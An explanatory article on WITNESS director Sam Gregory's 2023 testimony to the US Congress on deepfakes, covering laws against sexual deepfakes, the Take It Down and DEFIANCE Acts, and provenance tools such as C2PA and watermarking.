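# WITNESS's Testimony to the US Congress on Deepfakes and Generative AI

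## WITNESS and the two hearings of 2023

Sam Gregory, executive director of the human rights organization WITNESS, testified to the US Congress about deepfakes and generative AI twice in 2023, to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 12 September and to a House Oversight subcommittee on 8 November. He mainly asked for laws to protect people whom deepfakes already harm, reliable information about how media is made, and wider access to tools for detecting whether AI made a recording. "Deepfake" originally meant a video in which software swaps one person's face for another's. In the House, Gregory used the term more broadly for any realistic image, audio or video made or altered with AI, including cloned voices and invented photographs.

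### WITNESS and "Prepare, Don't Panic"

The musician Peter Gabriel, the Reebok Foundation and the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights founded WITNESS in 1992. A year earlier, a plumber with a camcorder had filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, and the founders thought that ordinary people with cameras could expose abuses elsewhere. According to WITNESS's *Our Story*, the organization first gave activists equipment and training and later moved into software. It worked with the Guardian Project to build ProofMode, an app that attaches the time and place of filming to a video. Another app, ObscuraCam, blurs the faces of people in a video who could be in danger. In much of his testimony, Gregory tried to preserve both proof of a video's origin and people's anonymity.

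Gregory joined WITNESS in 2000 and ran its programs before taking the top job. *Sam Gregory finally in the lead at Witness* (humanrightsdefenders.blog, 2023) reports that WITNESS announced his appointment on 4 April 2023. He had been in the role for five months when he appeared in the Senate. WITNESS later announced that he would step down on 28 August 2026.

Gregory drew on work that began on 11 June 2018, when WITNESS and First Draft, a Harvard-based project on misinformation, brought together thirty technologists, researchers and journalists. Much of what he told Congress five years later is already in the group's recommendations, published in WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018). The group wanted research on tracking a recording's origin and edits without endangering the person who made it, and wanted forensic researchers to share their methods with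 journalists and human rights investigators. WITNESS called the resulting program "Prepare, Don't Panic". The first of the twelve steps in *Prepare, Don't Panic* is to calm the rhetoric, on the grounds that "our words create many of the harms we fear".

The 2018 group also noticed who was missing, above all people from the Global South. WITNESS later held workshops in São Paulo in July 2019, in Pretoria that November, in Kuala Lumpur in March 2020 (which WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020) covers) and in Nairobi in March 2023. Gregory cited all four workshops to Congress.

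According to WITNESS's *Deepfakes* report from Brazil, participants in São Paulo expected attacks on the credibility of journalists and activists, and expected people to dismiss genuine video as fake. In Pretoria, WITNESS (2020) found that grassroots groups worried less about a foreign power faking a senior official's words, the scenario Americans tended to picture, than about mob violence set off by fakes and about their own state, which might doctor video to justify police action or discredit a protest leader. Vazquez Llorente, Castellanos and Agunwa (2023) reported that participants in the Nairobi workshop, just over 20 people from six African countries, feared both deepfakes and restrictive laws passed in the name of fighting them.

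These were one- and two-day meetings of invited people. They are decent evidence of what journalists and activists feared and wanted, but no evidence of how often anything happened. For numbers, Gregory relied on other people's research. The main worry in Nairobi was still "shallowfakes", images and clips that someone edits or mislabels without AI, and his House testimony does not mention them. The omission is understandable in a hearing about deepfakes, but a member who heard only Gregory could have thought AI was more central to the problem than his consultations suggested.

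### The two hearings

Congressional committees hold hearings to collect information and put it on the public record, often before they draft or amend a bill. They are free to ignore the advice witnesses give. Witnesses make a short oral statement, for which Gregory had five minutes in the House. They also submit written testimony for the record beforehand, which can run to many pages with footnotes. Most of Gregory's detail is in the written testimony. After the hearing, members may send written questions, and the witness's answers also become part of the record.

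The Senate hearing was about AI in general. The Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security held it, with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, as chair. As the title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) indicates, the subject was how to make AI systems more open to their users. But deepfakes came up early. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the full committee, described a family in her state who got a call from a scammer using a clone of their daughter's voice and demanding $10,000.

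Gregory was the only one of the four witnesses who started from human rights. Two of the others represented industry. Victoria Espinel led BSA | The Software Alliance, which speaks for companies that sell software to businesses, and Rob Strayer was head of policy at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies. The other, Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted developers to document their training data and outside auditors to check the documentation.

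The House hearing, held by the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, had a narrower subject. It was planned for 24 October but postponed. The House Oversight Committee's notice of *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023) gives no reason for the postponement and lists Gregory, the computer scientist David Doermann and Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, as witnesses. When the hearing took place on 8 November, Rao was no longer on the panel and two others had joined it. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), runs from 3:41 to 4:43 p.m., which left about half an hour for questions after the opening statements.

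Each of the House witnesses had a professional stake in some part of the answer:

- Mounir Ibrahim, a former diplomat, was an executive at Truepic, which sells technology that records a photo's time, date and location as someone takes it. Truepic belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose open standard attaches cryptographically signed information about a file's history to the file.
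- Doermann, of the State University of New York at Buffalo, had managed research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which began a program to detect manipulated images in 2014.
- Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University and the Democrats' choice of witness, studied civil rights and disinformation.

Gregory disclosed in his written testimony that WITNESS was also a C2PA member. Half the panel had therefore helped build or promote the standard under discussion, though Truepic had a product to sell and WITNESS had joined partly to press for privacy.

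### The technology in November 2023, and since

Gregory (2023), in *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, divided the technology into what almost anyone could do and what still took skill or money. The first group included cloning a voice, generating an image from a typed description, animating a single photo, and using a "nudifying" app to replace a clothed body with a plausible naked one. Realistic video of a complex scene and truly convincing face swaps remained out of most people's reach. His written text is somewhat inconsistent about cloning a voice from a few seconds of audio, which one passage treats as widely available and another as a matter for future research. At the hearing, he gave the amount of audio needed as one minute.

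He then gave the subcommittee four trends to expect:

1. The tools would get easier to instruct in plain language.
2. Users would be able to tailor the results more closely.
3. The results would look and sound more realistic.
4. Video would "eventually" catch up with images and audio.

The first trend has clearly come true, for video as well. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how people judge AI video, researchers prompted OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney to make clips on everyday health, environmental and entertainment topics. They could specify the scene and its look, which gives some support to the second trend too. They screened the clips for realism and chose 21 after a pilot test, so the study shows that anyone who can write a prompt and is willing to discard some results can get good clips.

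Whether people can still tell generated video from real footage is the best test of its realism and of how far video has caught up. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 untrained viewers judged 36 clips, half of them real. They recognized only 43% of the clips generated from text alone, which is worse than chance, but 79% of those generated from a still image. The study used only six clips per method and three different generators, so the particular tools may explain part of the gap. The clips imitated historical footage, film and media content, and nature scenes. These are quite different from phone footage of a protest, the material WITNESS cares about most, but they include scenes that Gregory said in 2023 most people could not yet generate.

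Viewers also got the real footage wrong 36% of the time.

AI-generated voices were already good in 2023, and listeners now struggle badly to recognize them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) covers experiments by Barrington and colleagues (2025) in which people took a clone for the same speaker as the original about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) did worse than chance on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, often confusing human and AI voices in both directions. Gregory had cited 2023 research in which people caught fake speech 73% of the time. The tasks differ too much for these results to show a trend, but none suggests that listeners are keeping up with the technology.

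So the forecast was right, though the evidence is thinnest on tailoring. It was also fairly safe, since Gregory put no date on any of the four trends. He made a riskier prediction in his written recommendations, that people would "soon" be unable to spot a wide range of deepfakes by eye or ear. Three years later, that is true of cloned voices and much text-generated video. *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (Castellanos and Santos, 2026) describes synthetic media as still getting cheaper and more realistic. Castellanos and Santos are former colleagues of Gregory's and work for WITNESS, so their account is not an independent check.

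### Harms and recommendations

Gregory spent more of his House statement on present harms than on future ones. He began with sexual deepfakes (synthetic sexual or intimate images of real people, made or shared without their consent) and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He then discussed voice-cloning scams, fake audio in politics (his written text gives cases from Sudan, Slovakia and the UK) and advertisers who steal actors' likenesses. In writing, he added fake video that can fool biometric identity checks, image generators that reproduce prejudice in their training data, and governments that cite the threat of deepfakes to justify restricting speech.

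The "liar's dividend" is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. It requires no deepfake, and the excuse becomes more plausible as the technology improves. Gregory, who credited the idea to the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, wrote that this was the most common problem in the suspected deepfakes WITNESS had helped to analyze. He gave no count, and the cases that reach an organization like his are not a random sample. But Ibrahim, as a diplomat, had seen governments dismiss images from conflict zones at the UN Security Council, and Mace raised the problem herself, with Hunter Biden's laptop as her example. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* mistook real clips for AI, which suggests that people would readily believe such a claim.

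Gregory made many of the same proposals at both hearings, and three terms recur in them. "Provenance" is information about how a piece of media was made, edited and distributed. "Disclosure" means telling people that AI was used, either through a label they can see or hear or through a signal that software can read. The "detection equity gap" is WITNESS's name for the lack of detection tools and skills among the people who most need them.

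| Subject | Senate, 12 September | House, 8 November |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Consult widely with communities that AI affects | Pass a targeted federal law on sexual deepfakes; consult affected groups on that and on CSAM |
| Provenance and disclosure | Standardize disclosure for AI-made content; keep provenance optional for other media | Much the same, with a warning that visible labels alone are unlikely to suffice |
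| Personal data in provenance | Prohibit by default | Do not collect by default |
| Detection | Fund research and tools that people can use in the US and abroad | Fund research and close the detection equity gap |
| Responsibility | Share duties among model developers, toolmakers and platforms | The same, as a "pipeline of responsibility" |
| Data privacy | Pass a comprehensive law; let people opt out of training data | Consider a comprehensive law |

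The clearest change is in the first row. Gregory told the senators about sexual deepfakes, but a law against them was not among the five policy options he gave them. Eight weeks later, at the House hearing, such a law was first on his list. That hearing was specifically about deepfakes, and in the weeks before it, news broke that boys at a New Jersey high school had made fake nude images of their classmates. Both Mace and the senior Democrat, Gerry Connolly, raised the case in their opening remarks.

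### Reception

Press coverage of the House hearing varied in how much it quoted the witnesses. Courthouse News, a legal news service, quoted Gregory at length, including his warning that governments could misuse provenance systems for surveillance. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Mace but none of the four witnesses.

The House Oversight Committee's Republican majority published its own summary, *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), on 9 November. It concluded that provenance could help to maintain public confidence and that legislation "may be necessary" to protect women and children from deepfake pornography. It illustrates the second point with a passage by Gregory on the growing number of sexual deepfake videos. The summary presents this as something he "spoke on", but the passage comes from his written testimony. At the hearing he said only a sentence on the subject, about how widely women and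 girls were targeted. A quotation from Ibrahim, which mentions estimates that 90% of new online content would be wholly or partly synthetic within one or two years, is also missing from the transcript. Nearly three years later, in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, the forensics expert Hany Farid estimated that half of widely viewed online content was fake. His figure measures something different, but it gives some idea of how much bolder the other forecasts in circulation were than Gregory's.

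Members' questions are another rough guide to interest. In the House, only Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked Gregory a question individually. Gregory otherwise answered only when Mace or Tim Burchett questioned every witness in turn. The House record lists written questions only from Connolly to Ibrahim. Senators asked more of Gregory. Four Democrats, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Hickenlooper and Peter Welch, sent him written questions. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, sent written questions to each of the other three witnesses but not to Gregory. Gregory's answers take up about seven pages of the Senate record, which the Government Publishing Office printed in 2025.

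## Laws to protect women, children and other groups at risk

Gregory's first recommendation to the House was a federal law against harms that deepfakes were already causing, especially sexual deepfakes and AI-generated CSAM. In his written testimony to the House Oversight Committee, he asked Congress to consult civil society organizations and the groups that suffer most from these harms. He also wanted robust protection for speech, including satire, and protection for people whose likeness others abuse. He proposed no offense, penalty or definition, and gave most of the detail in answer to questions.

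He kept this proposal separate from provenance and detection because those tools tell a viewer whether AI made an image. With a sexual deepfake, he told the subcommittee, "real versus fake is often beside the point". A fake nude can humiliate a girl even if every classmate who shares it knows an app made it. He had also pointed out to the Senate that the fake doesn't have to be good to do harm.

The argument is sound, but it makes lawmakers' job harder. A "made with AI" label does little for a girl shown in a deepfake, so a law that helps her has to restrict the image itself. Overton told the House that disclosure rules are much more acceptable under the First Amendment than outright restrictions.

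### The gap in federal law

"Revenge porn" laws punish people who share real intimate images without consent. A federal provision of this kind, 15 U.S.C. 6851, lets the person in the image sue. Mace said it applied to real images and videos but not to deepfakes. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, put the damages at $150,000 and asked whether the victim of a deepfake could still sue under it. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, Overton replied that there was an argument for it, and that the question was whether the argument was sound.

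Gregory told Mace that women and girls were protected by a patchwork of state laws, with no federal law. He wanted Congress to clarify individual liability and extend federal law to synthetic images that serve the same purpose as revenge porn. He also wanted platforms to do more, because anyone could find a fake of a public figure by typing her name and "deepfakes" into a search engine, while victims had to track down copies and repeatedly request their removal. He said the remedy should be accessible globally because WITNESS encountered cases all over the world.

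Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, had already introduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which would have banned the sharing of such images and given victims new ways to sue. Connolly co-sponsored it. Overton called it "a good start" and listed what mattered in such a law: criminal and civil penalties, liability for distributors as well as creators, and no "overly burdensome" requirement to prove intent. If prosecutors have to show that someone meant to hurt the victim, a person who shared the image for money or as a joke may escape punishment. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended.

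Connolly supported the bill but worried about satire, such as a caricaturist using AI to show a politician as the emperor with no clothes. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court ruling, public officials have to meet a high standard to win a libel case, and Connolly thought they had to put up with a fair amount of mockery. Overton agreed that satire and parody needed care but thought a pornographic fake of the same politician would go too far. He was also uneasy about sexual images of women in politics, even when they were satirical and labeled. Neither he nor Gregory offered a test for telling satire from abuse, which is the hardest part of drafting such a law.

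Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked about child sexual abuse material (CSAM), particularly how police could establish the age of a child in an AI-generated image, but nobody really answered him. Gregory said investigators have to sort through a large volume of synthesized and altered images along with everything else, and he asked for investment in tools to help them. Ibrahim suggested watermarks that police could use to trace an image. All four witnesses agreed that sexual images of children should be illegal whether or not the child is real.

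Doermann, who stressed that he was no legal scholar, said that older laws had required a victim and that lawmakers were closing the loophole. However, federal law already covered some computer-generated images. After the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly virtual child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* in 2002, Congress responded with the 2003 PROTECT Act, which covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The clearer gap was in the coverage of plain nudes like those nudifying apps produce, which may not count as sexually explicit.

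### What the "90 percent" figures measure

Mace told the hearing that more than 90% of deepfake images were pornographic. Connolly said that 96% of deepfake videos were non-consensual pornography. Neither named a source. Connolly's figure matches a 2019 count by the company Deeptrace, which found fewer than 15,000 deepfake videos online. In his written testimony, Overton put the share at 98% and added that women are the subjects of 99% of deepfake pornography. He took both numbers from a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a consumer website about security products.

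These are shares of the deepfake videos found online. They do not support Mace's claim about images, and they leave out cloned voices and anything people send each other privately. The pornographic share must be far lower under Gregory's broader definition of a deepfake, but nobody at the hearing had a figure for it.

The totals are also uncertain. Overton reported 21,019 new pornographic deepfake videos in 2023, up from 3,725 in 2022. Gregory cited a *WIRED* article based on an analysis that counted about 113,000 uploads in the first nine months of 2023. Uploads can include several copies of one video, and the two counts probably covered different sites. Gregory noted that his source left out social media, private sharing and manipulated photos. Both counts show steep growth, but neither measures how many women were affected. The case for a law is just as strong without the percentages,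 which Gregory did not use.

### Overton on women and communities of color

Overton treated sexual deepfakes as a threat to democracy as well as to the women depicted in them. He cited Nina Jankowicz, who briefly ran a federal board on disinformation and later found at least three fake sex videos of herself. He also cited the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. After she criticized Prime Minister Narendra Modi on the BBC, people shared a fake sex video of her more than 40,000 times and posted her home address. She stopped writing for a time and has since been unable to publish in India's news outlets.

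Overton claimed that such abuse drives women out of public life. He cited a 2019 study in which politically active women tweeted less after online attacks, and a survey of 14,000 girls in 31 countries, in which 12% of those who were often harassed had stopped using social media. This research makes his claim plausible, but it covers online abuse in general and cannot show how much deepfakes add to the effect.

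Overton's examples about race were more varied. In Putnam County, New York, high school students made a video in which a middle school principal appeared to say that Black students should go back to Africa and to threaten them with a machine gun. The school district disciplined the students, but the sheriff's office found that they had committed no crime. Overton also described a probable deepfake of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, in which Vallas seemed to shrug off police killings. "That candidate lost", he told the subcommittee. But the clip appeared just before the first round of voting, in which Vallas came first, and he lost the runoff five weeks later, so the case is poor evidence that a deepfake can swing an election.

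A law limited to sexual images would have covered neither the Putnam County video nor the Chicago one. To address harms like these, Gregory proposed a broader approach to regulation, which he had set out in the Senate.

### Rights-based and risk-based regulation

In his prepared statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Gregory asked for a rights-based approach to AI law and "not only a risk-based approach". A risk-based law sorts uses of AI by how much damage they could do and puts the strictest duties on the most dangerous, while a rights-based law protects everyone's rights, such as privacy, whatever the use. Gregory argued that the danger of synthetic media depends on the context and on whom it affects, which makes high-risk uses hard to define in advance. He also thought that risk-based rules leave much of the responsibility to companies, and that the people already most at risk are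 likely to be left unprotected.

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked whether people should be able to opt out of having their data used to train AI models. Gregory replied in writing that if privacy is a right, the law should protect it by default, so companies should have to get people to opt in.

Espinel, of the software association BSA, also wanted a new law and told senators not to wait. Her law would apply to high-risk uses, mainly systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or health care. Companies that develop or use such systems would have to run a risk management program, carry out a yearly impact assessment and publicly certify that they had done both. The assessment would examine the harm a system could do and ways to reduce it. Software that reminds people to attach a file to an email would be exempt.

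Gregory also wanted impact assessments, but he wanted them to focus on human rights and be combined with outside audits. Espinel's plan is more precise and well suited to addressing biased automated decisions. However, a nudifying app would probably fall outside her definition of high risk because it doesn't make decisions about jobs or loans, and Gregory was worried about this sort of gap.

Others wanted to start from existing law. Strayer, of the technology association ITI, said that fraud law, criminal law and the Civil Rights Act already cover some of the risks, and that Congress should find out where they fall short before writing new laws. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had concluded from talking to experts that existing law could deal with "the vast majority of concerns". In a letter to the subcommittee, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that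 compulsory audits would be slow and subjective and could give opponents of AI several chances to block it. He wanted regulators to exhaust their existing powers first, including product recalls and the rules against unfair and deceptive practices.

This disagreement mostly disappears on sexual deepfakes. Strayer and Young both accepted new laws where existing law had gaps, and Mace identified such a gap eight weeks later. Gregory had told Cantwell in September that there was room for legislation on sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and potentially on political advertisements. His broader framework was harder to act on because he said little about which rights people could enforce, or against whom.

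Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked Gregory in writing how AI-generated disinformation affects people who do not speak English. Gregory answered that deepfakes were already common in Spanish and other languages, and mentioned one in favor of the Mexican presidential candidate Xóchitl Gálvez. He said most generative AI worked best in English, fairly well in Spanish and badly in languages such as Punjabi and Tamil. He wrote that companies should employ or work with speakers of other languages when they design and tune their models, and should pay for human moderators.

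He also expected the liar's dividend to increase the burden on these communities to prove that their footage was real. Overton's testimony to the House Oversight Committee supports the point about moderation. He cited a finding that Facebook had failed to put warning labels on 70% of misinformation in Spanish, compared with 29% in English.

### From the hearings to the Take It Down Act

Mace's subcommittee returned to the subject in March 2024 with a hearing on the harm deepfakes do. Dorota Mani, whose daughter was one of the students targeted in New Jersey, testified, which provided some of the consultation Gregory had asked for. Carl Szabo, general counsel of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, also testified. NetChoice's *Today*, a press release about his testimony, reports that he urged members to reject "reactive, heavy-handed proposals" and instead update existing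 law and encourage voluntary measures by industry. The release names no bill that he opposed, and extending a revenge porn law to deepfakes would fit his description of an update.

In his statement for the 2023 Senate hearing, Ted Cruz urged colleagues to "pause before we regulate", but in 2024 he and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act. Cruz said the bill was prompted by the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nudes of her, and whose family had struggled for months to get Snapchat to remove them. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it into law on 19 May 2025.

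The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. They can therefore win without proving intent, which meets Overton's concern. But for a forgery of a child, they must prove intent to humiliate, harass or otherwise abuse the child or to arouse someone sexually. A person who makes a fake but keeps it private does not commit the publishing offense.

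The second half of the Act requires sites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice. The duty to look for copies partly addresses Gregory's complaint, but a victim still has to contact each platform separately, and a cropped or edited version may not count as identical. A general search engine does not obviously fit the definition of a covered platform.

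The DEFIANCE Act would amend 15 U.S.C. 6851 to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, which would fill the gap that Mace identified. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress women and children in photos on a large scale. The bill then went to the House, which must pass it before it can become law.

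The 2024 text of the DEFIANCE Act follows Gregory's reasoning more closely than the Take It Down Act does, because it counts an image as a forgery even if a label or context reveals that it is fake. Both texts define a forgery as something a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real image, which leaves out crude fakes even though they can also do harm.

| Gregory's request | Take It Down Act | DEFIANCE Act (2024 Senate text) |
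|---|---|---|
| Federal law on sexual deepfakes | Yes, through criminal law | Yes, through lawsuits |
| Clear individual liability | For publishing or threatening to publish | Also for making a fake with intent to share it |
| No need to chase every copy | Partly: identical copies on each platform | No |
| Action on search engines | Not clearly | No |
| AI-generated CSAM | Partly: only if the child is identifiable | Partly: only if the child is identifiable |
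| Help for victims abroad | Partly: removal requests are not limited to Americans | Not clearly |

### The dispute over mandatory removal

Civil liberties groups objected mainly to the 48-hour rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that platforms would have too little time to check whether a request was justified and would delete whatever someone complained about. The Act encourages this because it protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith and can punish one that leaves unlawful material up. It also has no procedure for the person who posted the image to contest the removal.

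Some of the critics had campaigned for years for laws against image-based abuse. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, whose president is the law professor Mary Anne Franks, supported making the publication of sexual deepfakes a crime but warned that people could misuse the removal process. Overton had recommended Franks's work to Connolly in 2023 for its argument that sexual deepfakes contribute little to free speech.

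An obvious cartoon of Connolly's naked emperor would be safe, because nobody could mistake it for a photograph. A realistic version might be safe from prosecution, since the crime does not cover matters of public concern, but the removal rule has no such exception. The politician depicted could ask a platform to take the picture down, and a cautious platform would probably agree. The law therefore falls short of the robust protection for satire that Gregory wanted.

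Supporters reply that the rule is meant to be fast, because an intimate image can spread through a school in an afternoon and a review that takes weeks does little to help the person in it. Requests must include a signature and a good-faith statement, and they can only concern intimate images, a much narrower category than offensive or false content. The comparison with copyright law helps both sides, because copyright owners have been able to demand removals since 1998, but the person who posted the material can object and get it restored. A similar right to object in the Take It Down Act would protect satirists and journalists without delaying the first removal.

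## Provenance and disclosure for AI-made media

Gregory's second recommendation dealt with AI-made media that is lawful to share but easy to misread. In his statement to the House, *Testimony of Sam Gregory, Executive Director, WITNESS*, Gregory (2023) wrote that most people who make synthetic media do so for work, creativity or ordinary communication. He wanted viewers to be able to find out how AI had shaped what they see and hear, without treating every use of AI as deception. He had no faith in advice such as counting the fingers in a picture, because the tools would soon stop making such mistakes.

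### Labels, watermarks and signed metadata

In 2023, people used the word "watermarking" for several different techniques. Gregory complained about the confusion in his Senate statement (2023) and distinguished visible labels, invisible watermarks and cryptographically signed metadata.

A visible label is a note such as "Made with AI" on an image or at the start of a video. Anyone who understands the language can read it, but it usually shows only that AI was involved. People can crop it out or cover it, and specialized tools can remove it without a trace. It can also be lost by accident, such as when someone shares a clip from the middle of a labeled video. Gregory thought labels were useful in particular settings, such as election advertising.

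An invisible watermark is a slight change to the pixels or sound that software can recognize. Google's SynthID, which came out two weeks before the Senate hearing, adds them to images. The watermark typically records that a particular company's tool made the content, and it often survives cropping, filters and compression. But only software with the right decoder can read it, and in 2023 companies had no common system. Publishing the decoder would let everyone check for the watermark, but it could also let bad actors remove it or add it to real footage. Ibrahim (2023) gave this warning in *Written Statement by Mounir Ibrahim, Executive Vice President, Truepic*, which he submitted to a Senate forum three weeks after the House hearing.

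Under the C2PA standard, when a compatible camera, generator or editing program creates or changes a file, it records what it did in metadata, calculates a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone later alters the picture or the record, software can show that the two no longer match. On a compatible site, a viewer can click an icon to see the Content Credentials, which may include the tool, the date and the edits.

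The provenance record can be lost because it is stored beside the picture in the file. A screenshot doesn't include it, and Ibrahim wrote that most social media platforms stripped such data from uploads. Software can sometimes match a file to a stored copy of its record, but a platform has to look for it. A signature can also be wrong. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its C2PA service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture taken with another camera.

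Gregory expected any effective system to combine signed metadata with labels, watermarks or both.

### What survives when someone edits a video

In his written answers to Senator Schatz, printed by the Senate Commerce Committee, Gregory mentioned a phone video with synthetic audio in only part of it. Suppose a woman films a protest march with C2PA switched on, and a friend adds an AI voice-over. The editing app puts "Made with AI" in a corner of the picture and lists the new audio in the signed record. The voice generator also embeds a hidden watermark in the sound. A stranger then crops the picture and reposts the video on another site.

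| Method | What is left | What a viewer can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Nothing, if the crop removes the corner | Nothing |
| Invisible watermark | Probably the signal in the sound | That AI made the voice, if the viewer or the site has the decoder |
| C2PA metadata | The whole record if the cropping app and the site both support it, otherwise often nothing | That a phone recorded the pictures, AI added the voice and someone cropped the result |

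A "Made with AI" label would be too coarse here even if it stayed attached. One viewer might read it and decide the march never happened. Another, who knows the march was real, might assume the voice belongs to someone who was there. Only the C2PA record would correct both mistakes, and it is also easy to lose.

Gregory expected this kind of mixture to become normal. He told Schatz that people have a right to know about "substantively AI-based content", especially where they would not expect it, but he did not say how much AI use would qualify. A paragraph that a dyslexic person tidied with AI presumably would not, but a voice-over is harder to classify.

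### How someone made it, but not who

A full record of a video's history can endanger the person who filmed it. If the credentials on footage of a police beating include the time, the place and the phone's owner, the police can find the witness. WITNESS had warned about this since 2019 and raised it within C2PA, where it joined the technical working group and co-chaired the task force on threats and harms. The C2PA standard does not require anyone to reveal their identity, but Gregory worried about what companies and governments would do with it once it was widely used.

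His conditions for any system were these:

- It should show how someone made a piece of media, and the explanation should not depend on who they are.
- It should not collect personal data by default. People may add such data if they know about it and agree.
- Provenance for media made without AI should always be opt-in.
- People should be able to redact sensitive details. Gregory compared this to platforms' "real name" rules, which can put survivors of domestic violence in danger.
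- Authoritarian governments should not be able to turn the system easily against their critics.

Some users need to record details that others have to hide. Ibrahim described an anti-corruption group's project in Ukraine that used a Truepic and Microsoft system to document damage to more than 600 cultural sites. According to the group, prosecutors opened at least ten investigations using the images. The images would have been much less useful to them without a time or place. Opt-in provenance suits both the investigators and the witness to the beating, because each can decide what to record.

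If credentials are optional, plenty of honest footage will have none. Gregory warned that people might then discredit a citizen journalist who omits credentials for safety or lacks access to the tools, while trusting a foreign state broadcaster that attaches credentials to everything. The broadcaster's journalism can be unreliable even if its files have complete credentials. So viewers should treat credentials as information about a file and not take their absence as a sign of falsehood.

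The hardest problem with his proposal is probably that files without credentials will look more suspicious as credentials become more common. His main answer was public education.

### The pipeline of responsibility

Gregory wanted model developers, toolmakers and platforms to share responsibility because a signal reaches the viewer only if every company along the way preserves it. A model developer might build in a watermark, a toolmaker might write the signed record and a platform might keep and display both. He told Schatz that platforms could not do the job alone because they cannot reliably detect unmarked AI content at scale. His "pipeline" also included the people who make and watch synthetic media, but he did not want viewers to have to run several tools to check one clip. He did not say what each company would have to do or what penalty it would face, so legislators would have had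 to work out most of the scheme themselves.

Provenance measures are easier to defeat in open-source models, because anyone can download and change the models. Hickenlooper asked about a case in which someone had removed a watermark by changing one line of code. In his written answer, Gregory still defended openness, because outside researchers can examine an open model for bias and people can adapt it to languages and places that large companies serve badly. Researchers at the University of Maryland had used one of Meta's open models to study watermarking. However, people can also adapt open models to make sexual deepfakes and CSAM, or to evade content rules.

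Gregory suggested putting the watermark in the training data or the model, where it is harder to remove, and considering laws that would require people to keep it. Meta had published a method of this kind, Stable Signature, a month before the House hearing. Gregory also saw problems with marking training data. Many datasets without such signals were already in use, and small developers might not be able to build reliable watermarks, which could strengthen the largest companies.

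Krishnan was blunter. In Cantwell's *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement Remarks* (2023), which includes her exchange with the witnesses, he says Congress should require all models, open or closed, to watermark images and video, and require developers to supply a tool that detects the watermark. This would work for companies Congress can regulate, but would do little about someone who already has a model on their laptop that doesn't watermark its output.

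### Surveillance, deletion and election ads

In the House, Eric Burlison asked Gregory how to authenticate content "without creating a surveillance state or suppressing free expression". Gregory replied that viewers might need to know that someone had used AI to alter part of a video, but not that a particular political satirist had made it.

According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, William Timmons asked Doermann whether Congress could require altered videos to include an IP address, location, time and date, and punish people who made them without this information. If a video lacked the metadata, Timmons suggested, "we would know that it is malicious", and AI could find and delete it. Doermann objected that people with bad intentions would ignore the rule, that it would force individuals to mark their content, and that people can forge metadata and even the traces a camera leaves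 in its pictures. Timmons answered that Congress could at least start with Americans.

His idea, which nobody asked Gregory about, would have violated nearly all of Gregory's conditions. An IP address and a location can identify the person who made a video, and automatic deletion would remove citizen journalists' footage along with the fakes.

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bipartisan bill to ban fraudulent AI-generated content in political ads, and was also working on disclaimers for less extreme cases, with an exception for satire. Gregory agreed that elections were a good place to start, with both a visible label and metadata that explains it. The Senate Rules Committee approved the ban and a disclaimer bill in May 2024, but neither became law.

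Ibrahim made the commercial case for C2PA, telling the House that Truepic's camera technology, used by hundreds of businesses including Equifax and Ford, reduced costs, risk and fraud. He urged the government to put credentials on its own communications and later told senators that platforms must stop stripping them. Both steps would help Truepic sell its product. Still, he agreed with Gregory that credentials on real photos should be optional and that credentials, which he compared to nutrition labels, do not prove that content is true.

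### Federal proposals

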